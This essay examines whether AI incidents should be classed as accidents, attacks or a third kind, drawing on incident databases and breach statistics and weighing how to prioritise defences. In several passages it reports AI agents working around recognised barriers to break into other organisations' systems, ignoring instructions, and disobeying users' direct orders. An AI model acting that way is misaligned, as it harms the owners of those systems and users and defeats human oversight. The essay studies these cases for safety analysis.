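Incidents in which an AI agent does the damage amount to a third kind, alongside accidents and attacks. No person wanted the harm, but the agent worked against somebody's defences or orders. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes a similar approach, grading each case by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people, in four tiers based on the oversight needed to catch or stop it. Developers can use these grades to decide what safeguards to build, which is hard to do from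 the labels "accident" and "attack" alone.

A separate class is useful only if people can tell which incidents belong in it, and the evidence they need is rarely public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI incident databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning, because developers regard it as sensitive and reporting is voluntary. A news story about a breached portal may not reveal whether the agent recognised a refusal and worked around it or got in by accident because nothing blocked it. The cryptocurrency case would be hard to classify even with the logs, because the wallet was openly accessible and the model overcame no defence, but the question of permission had come up in its reasoning.

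Editors could avoid part of this dispute by recording separately whether any person wanted the harm and whether the agent got past a barrier it had recognised as one. No person wanted the harm in any of these four cases, so anyone who needs a two-way split by human intent can class them all as accidents. The second record would still show that the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases got past a barrier they had recognised, that the Replit agent got past only an instruction, and that Claude, in the mistaken-target case, apparently did neither.

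### What each choice does to a tally

So far the choice has had little effect on the largest counts. Of the 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) with MIT labels, 261 fall under system failures, and 253 of those are for lack of capability or robustness. If each incident has only one heading, at most eight can be cases of AI pursuing its own goals. These figures mostly predate the 2026 cases, but even if all 19 of OpenAI's published cases became separate incidents, they would be only about 1% of the database. The effect on a single year's count would be larger, since the AIID has 362 incidents from 2025 and 19 more would be about 5% of the total.

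The Agent Incident Registry is more sensitive to how an agent's unprompted break-in is classified. Kumar and colleagues reserve the safety-failure class for events without an adversary, so these break-ins count as accidents. Among the records where an agent acted, accidents outnumber attacks by 77 to 44. If the break-ins counted as attacks, 17 of the 77 would have to move for attacks to take the lead. The 43 accidents involving physical machines are unlikely to be break-ins, so half of the 34 involving generative AI would have to be. Putting break-ins in a third class would matter less, because all 34 would have to move there before attacks led, by 44 to 43. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many of the 34 involved an agent working around somebody's defences.

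The number of records also depends on what counts as one event. The AIID has a single record for the break-in, *Incident 1604*, which lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and one of the two harmed parties. The OECD monitor has at least four entries on it, from 21 July, 25 July, 31 July and 6 August. Counting each action separately could produce many more records. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during its tests (a different 19 from OpenAI's), but its researchers traced them to "a few connected behaviors" and declined to call them 19 cases. Another AIID record covers 53 instances of OpenAI's agents posting users' images to outside websites.

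If databases began to admit milder disobedience by AI agents, the way those cases were classified could decide whether intentional or unintentional incidents lead. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 cases from October 2025 to March 2026 in which agents disobeyed their users' direct orders, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, which relays a report in the Guardian. Most of these might not meet the AIID's harm test, since disobeying a user need not hurt anyone. But if 700 such cases joined the AIID's 1,600 incidents, and those 1,600 were split evenly between intentional and unintentional, which is close to the MIT tracker's latest figure, putting all the new cases in one category would give it a lead of 1,500 to 800.

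| The 700 cases count as | Intentional or attack | Unintentional or accident | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 35% | 65% | – |
| Attacks | 65% | 35% | – |
| A third kind | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The same events would support a large majority of accidents, a large majority of attacks or no majority at all.

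## Whether the more common cause should get more attention

Knowing exactly how last year's AI incidents divided between accidents and attacks is not enough to set priorities. That also requires premise 5, that recent proportions will hold for the next few years, and a reason to think that effort spent on the more common cause does more good. The counts don't establish either, and there may be no reason to believe the second even if the first is true.

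### Attackers adapt, and ordinary use grows

When engineers fix a fault in a self-driving car, the fault doesn't look for another way to cause a crash. Attackers do look for another way in. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest of the telecoms company's yearly reports on data breaches, describes intruders who seem to rely less on Cobalt Strike, a well-known hacking tool, now that defenders are better at detecting it. More of them use the same remote-desktop software and private networks as the victim's own staff. (The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 are an awkward exception, since nobody wanted the harm and yet they too worked around obstacles.)

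A low count of attacks is hard to interpret. Defences may be good, in which case cutting them because attacks are rare would soon lead to more attacks. The tools may be too weak, in which case attacks will rise when the tools improve, as deepfake fraud did after 2021. Or few criminals may be interested yet, because there is little to steal from an AI system that only answers questions. That could change once the system can make payments.

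AI is giving attackers better tools. Verizon considers current coding assistants good enough to help them write programs that exploit software flaws, or even discover new flaws. Exploiting flaws accounted for 32% of the techniques for breaking into systems that people sought from Anthropic's models. It is also now the most common way in, and was the first step in 31% of breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse, up from 20% a year earlier. These figures don't show that AI caused the rise. Fewer than 2.5% of all the AI-assisted techniques were rare ones, although Verizon warns that progress in AI could quickly make its assessment obsolete.

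More capable tools do not necessarily lead to more harm, because defenders can use them too. AI systems have recently helped find many new software flaws, and Verizon advises organisations to prepare for many fixes as a result.

However, a fix protects nobody until organisations install it. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw on the US government's list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025 they fully patched only 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, down from 38% the year before. Attackers exploit some of the listed flaws almost every day, and four-fifths of those date from before 2024.

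Wider use of AI by attackers also doesn't always lead to more break-ins. Many attackers use AI for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or install malware. AI-written text in malicious emails had already doubled by the previous year's report, and phishing made up 44% of the break-in techniques that people sought from Anthropic's models. Yet phishing was the first step in 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that better English may not be enough to fool more employees. Its data exclude frauds against private individuals, where AI may have helped criminals more.

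Accidents multiply because more people use AI. According to Verizon, 45% of employees now use AI regularly on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and two-thirds of users do so through accounts their employer doesn't control. Some send company material, most often source code, to unauthorised AI services, presumably in most cases just to finish their work. This is now the third most common non-malicious action that leak-prevention software detects among staff, and its share has quadrupled in a year.

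The proportions of accidents and attacks would stay the same only if both grew at the same rate, which they need not do. Crashes of self-driving vehicles rose 1.9-fold from 2024 to 2025, although the rate per mile fell. Suppose AI accidents and attacks were equally common, and all AI accidents then grew at that pace for a year. Attacks would rise from 50% to 61% of the total if they tripled that year, but fall to 44% if they grew by only half.

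### A forecast to 2030

One published forecast, which began at a hackathon, is that the yearly number of recorded AI incidents in 2030 will be 6 to 11 times its recent level. That would mean growth of about 43% to 62% a year for five years. The number rose 55% from 2024 to 2025.

The forecasters trained two statistical models on the AI Incident Database (AIID). The first, a Poisson regression, predicts the yearly total. It treats incidents as independent events and multiplies the expected total by a constant factor each year. The counts began to climb steeply around 2021, so the forecasters let the factor change then. They also gave recent years extra weight. The second, a logistic regression, divides the total among the seven MIT risk categories. The forecasters then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

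The forecasters also tested the method by training it on earlier years and predicting 2022 to 2024. It did much better than a naive forecast, which extended the recent average, in 2024, when incidents surged, but it did not beat that forecast every year. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the forecasters chose 2021 as the turning point after seeing what followed. They also used the errors from these tests to set the width of their ranges, so the tests can't independently show whether the ranges are wide enough.

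The categories with the fastest predicted growth are malicious actors, misinformation and AI system safety failures. Most malicious-actor incidents are attacks and most safety failures are accidents, so the forecast doesn't support concentrating on either attacks or accidents. It also assumes that growth never levels off and that no new policy affects it. A statistical trend can't be used to predict a better defence or a new kind of fraud, which are the events most likely to change the split.

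### What other fields' counts are worth

Organisations have counted data breaches for much longer than AI incidents, but their findings about the causes still differ widely. In the second half of 2025, public bodies in New South Wales reported 87 breaches to the state's privacy regulator, the Information and Privacy Commission NSW. Its *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026) lists human error as a cause of 87% of them and an attack as a cause of 24%. Some breaches had both causes.

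Over the same six months, Australia's national scheme, which covers businesses and federal agencies, received 670 notifications. IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026) attributes 405 of these to attacks and 194 to human error. Similarly, for the full year, *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, from the national regulator (OAIC), attributes 716 of 1,205 breaches to malicious or criminal activity.

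Britain's figures look more like those of New South Wales. About 75% of the breaches reported to the British regulator in early 2025 were "non-cyber", according to *You've been warned* (2025) by the law firm Slaughter and May. The summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which uses data from many countries, is at the other extreme.

| Records | Period | Errors | Attacks |
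|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales public bodies | July–December 2025 | 87% | 24% |
| British regulator | January–March 2025 | About 75% non-cyber | About 25% cyber |
| Australian national scheme | July–December 2025 | 29% | 60% |
| Verizon | November 2024–October 2025 | 8% | 61% for system intrusion alone |

"Non-cyber" is a little broader than "accidental", since it would include the theft of a paper file. Even so, the share of errors ranges from 8% to 87% within one field in a single year. Each row covers different organisations, with different rules about what they must report.

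Verizon's figures have also swung widely. In its 2024 edition, errors accounted for 2,671 of 10,626 breaches, or 25%. Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* (2024), a chapter of that edition, puts the number of error breaches at about five times the previous year's and attributes the increase partly to new contributors, several of which receive mandatory breach notifications. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) takes the increase as support for an old suspicion that errors are more common than news coverage and professional investigations suggest. Mandatory AI reporting in the EU could similarly raise the recorded share of accidents.

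The error share then fell to 12% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2026. By 2026 Verizon's analysts had become better at collecting breaches in bulk from extortion and espionage campaigns. Error breaches fell from 2,671 to 1,750, but all other breaches rose from 7,955 to 20,874. Even if the number of errors had not changed, their share would have dropped to about 11%. Verizon gives the margin of random error for its 2026 breach figures as 0.9 percentage points, far smaller than the 17-point fall over two years.

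In aviation, professional investigators try to establish whether a crash was deliberate, so counts of accidents and sabotage don't depend only on press reports. They don't always succeed, and the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in 2014 remains unexplained. Deliberate crashes are a small minority, but on 11 September 2001 hijackers used four airliners to kill almost 3,000 people, more than eight times as many as died in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Airlines then reinforced their cockpit doors, even though accidents were still more common than hijackings.

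### Harm averted per unit of effort

The airlines' choice makes sense if the aim is to avert as much harm as possible with the effort available. For any one measure, the calculation is

$$\text{harm averted per unit of effort} = \frac{\text{incidents} \times \text{average harm} \times \text{share prevented}}{\text{effort}}$$

How much attention each cause should get depends on the number of incidents, the harm per incident, the share of incidents that a measure would prevent, and the effort it would take. Suppose there are 80 accidents and 20 attacks, all equally harmful. One measure would prevent 10% of the accidents, and another, for the same effort, would prevent 60% of the attacks. The first would prevent 8 incidents and the second 12, even though accidents are four times as common.

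Changing a single assumption can reverse the result. The table shows how much harm the same effort averts when each assumption is changed separately. The unit is the harm from one of the original incidents.

| Assumption | Measure against accidents | Measure against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 12 |
| Half of the blocked attackers succeed some other way | 8 | 6 |
| The measure against attacks takes twice the effort | 8 | 6 |
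| The average attack does twice the harm | 8 | 24 |
| There are 90 accidents and 10 attacks | 9 | 6 |

Frequency matters, as the last row shows, but it can't determine the order of priority by itself. The second row applies only to attacks, and in this example the advantage disappears once a third of the blocked attackers find another route. An estimate of how many attacks a measure blocks is therefore an upper limit on how many it prevents.

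The measure that comes out ahead shouldn't get all the money, either. Once it has stopped 12 of the 20 attacks, only 8 remain, and a second measure that was just as effective would stop 60% of those, or 4.8. The measure against accidents would still prevent 8 of them, so it should come next. Funding should depend on how much the next unit of effort would achieve, which changes with what people have already done.

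Some security specialists already use incident counts this way. In an appendix to Verizon's 2024 report, HALOCK Security Labs and the Center for Internet Security describe a method based on the VERIS Community Database, a public collection that held about 7,500 security incidents when they began. They compare how often each kind of equipment appears in the incidents with how well an organisation protects it. Equipment that attackers often compromise and the organisation protects poorly gets a high "expectancy" score. The organisation then combines this score with a separate estimate of impact. HALOCK and the Center avoided the word "probability" because the score doesn't refer to a time period.

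Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's 2026 report, similarly warns against treating a share of breaches as an organisation's chance of being attacked. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, featured in 48% of breaches, but that figure leaves out every organisation that had no breach, or had one that nobody noticed or reported. He advises readers to start from the pattern in their industry and adjust it for their own history, the results of test break-ins and any gaps in their defences. The same advice would suit a hospital or a bank that consults the AIID.

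### Accidents first, or attacks first

The best argument for starting with accidents is that the fixes last. When a developer corrects a fault in a product, every user benefits, and no opponent is trying to undo the fix. Aviation deaths fell over a long period partly because the industry repeated this process after each crash. The people who need to act are also usually easy to find, because they made or run the system, whereas a scammer may be anonymous and in another country.

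Accidents may also be neglected. The law firm Slaughter and May says that businesses overlook breaches caused by error because they concentrate on cyberattacks, even though breaches caused by error often do more harm to individuals. Its example is the British Ministry of Defence's accidental disclosure of personal data from a relocation scheme for Afghans. This is the firm's judgement and not a measurement, but if it is right, the easiest ways to prevent accidents may still be untried.

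Those who would start with attacks can point to the worst cases. Williams and Yampolskiy, whose count of 92 incidents is the usual evidence that accidents predominate, judge how dangerous an AI component could be by asking how much damage a hostile person could do after taking control of it. They treat the answer as an upper limit and expect the harm from an accident to be much smaller almost every time. Since most AI failures are not malicious, typical harm falls below the limit, but they don't use the low share of attacks to rank accidents above attacks. If losses from attacks are heavy-tailed, the rare cases near that limit could outweigh all the others.

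Defences also take time to build, so organisations that waited until attacks dominated the counts would start late. In each of four years, 60% to 70% of the known exploited flaws in Verizon's data were still open a week after detection, however mature the organisation. A single measure can also sometimes block many attacks. Abuse of passwords and other credentials occurred at some stage in 39% of the breaches that involved neither error nor insider misuse, so a second login check would obstruct a large share of them.

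Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different systems. A tool that predicts how many nurses a ward needs offers little to an attacker, but its errors could affect every shift. Most of the harm done with voice-cloning software happens while the software is working as intended. Anyone deciding between the two approaches for a particular product can learn more from what the product can do and who would gain from abusing it than from the proportion of accidents to attacks across all AI incidents.

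### Measures that serve both, and where they conflict

Sometimes a single measure can reduce both accidents and attacks, which makes it unnecessary to choose between them. In the example with 80 accidents and 20 attacks, a measure that prevented 15% of each would avert 15 incidents, more than either specialised measure. It can be much less effective against attacks than a dedicated defence and still prevent more incidents overall, because it applies to all 100.

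Some measures prevent both accidents and attacks. When a database is left open to the internet by mistake, the breach is recorded as an error if a security researcher finds it first, but Verizon may record it as hacking if criminals find it first and steal the data. Closing the database prevents both. Similarly, an AI agent that can reach only the files its task requires can't delete any others, whether through a misunderstanding or because a stranger tricked it.

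Recovery plans can also help regardless of why a system failed. Backups of company data, for example, help after ransomware and after an agent's mistake. Williams and Yampolskiy rate AI systems on four criteria that don't depend on the cause of a failure: how long the system's outputs take to have an effect, how visible its state is, how closely people watch it and how easily they can correct a failure. A system scores well on the last criterion if operators can switch it off without disrupting anything else, or if a backup can quickly take over.

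Testing can help prevent harm from both accidents and attacks, especially if the testers behave like attackers. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a study in which Uesato and colleagues trained an AI system against deliberately hostile disturbances instead of random ones. The hostile disturbances exposed failures that random ones would almost never have revealed. Such failures could still happen by accident after release, when a system is used in far more situations than any test covers.

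But protection against one danger can worsen another. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit, behind a door reinforced to keep hijackers out, and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An emergency override for an AI system poses the same dilemma, because it must be quick for operators to reach but inaccessible to intruders.

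Preventing attacks can also conflict with preventing accidents. A company worried about attacks wants to install a security fix at once, while one worried about accidents wants to test it first in case it breaks something. Publishing the details of a failure helps other developers avoid it but may also show an attacker how to cause it.

Training an image-recognition system to resist attacks can make it more prone to accidental errors. Many systems rely on patterns too faint for people to notice. These patterns improve accuracy but also let an attacker fool the system with changes that nobody can see. Developers can train a system to ignore them, but Williams and Yampolskiy note that it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. A hospital whose scans nobody is trying to alter would do better with the more accurate version, while a bank that checks customers' faces might accept some extra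 errors to keep thieves out.
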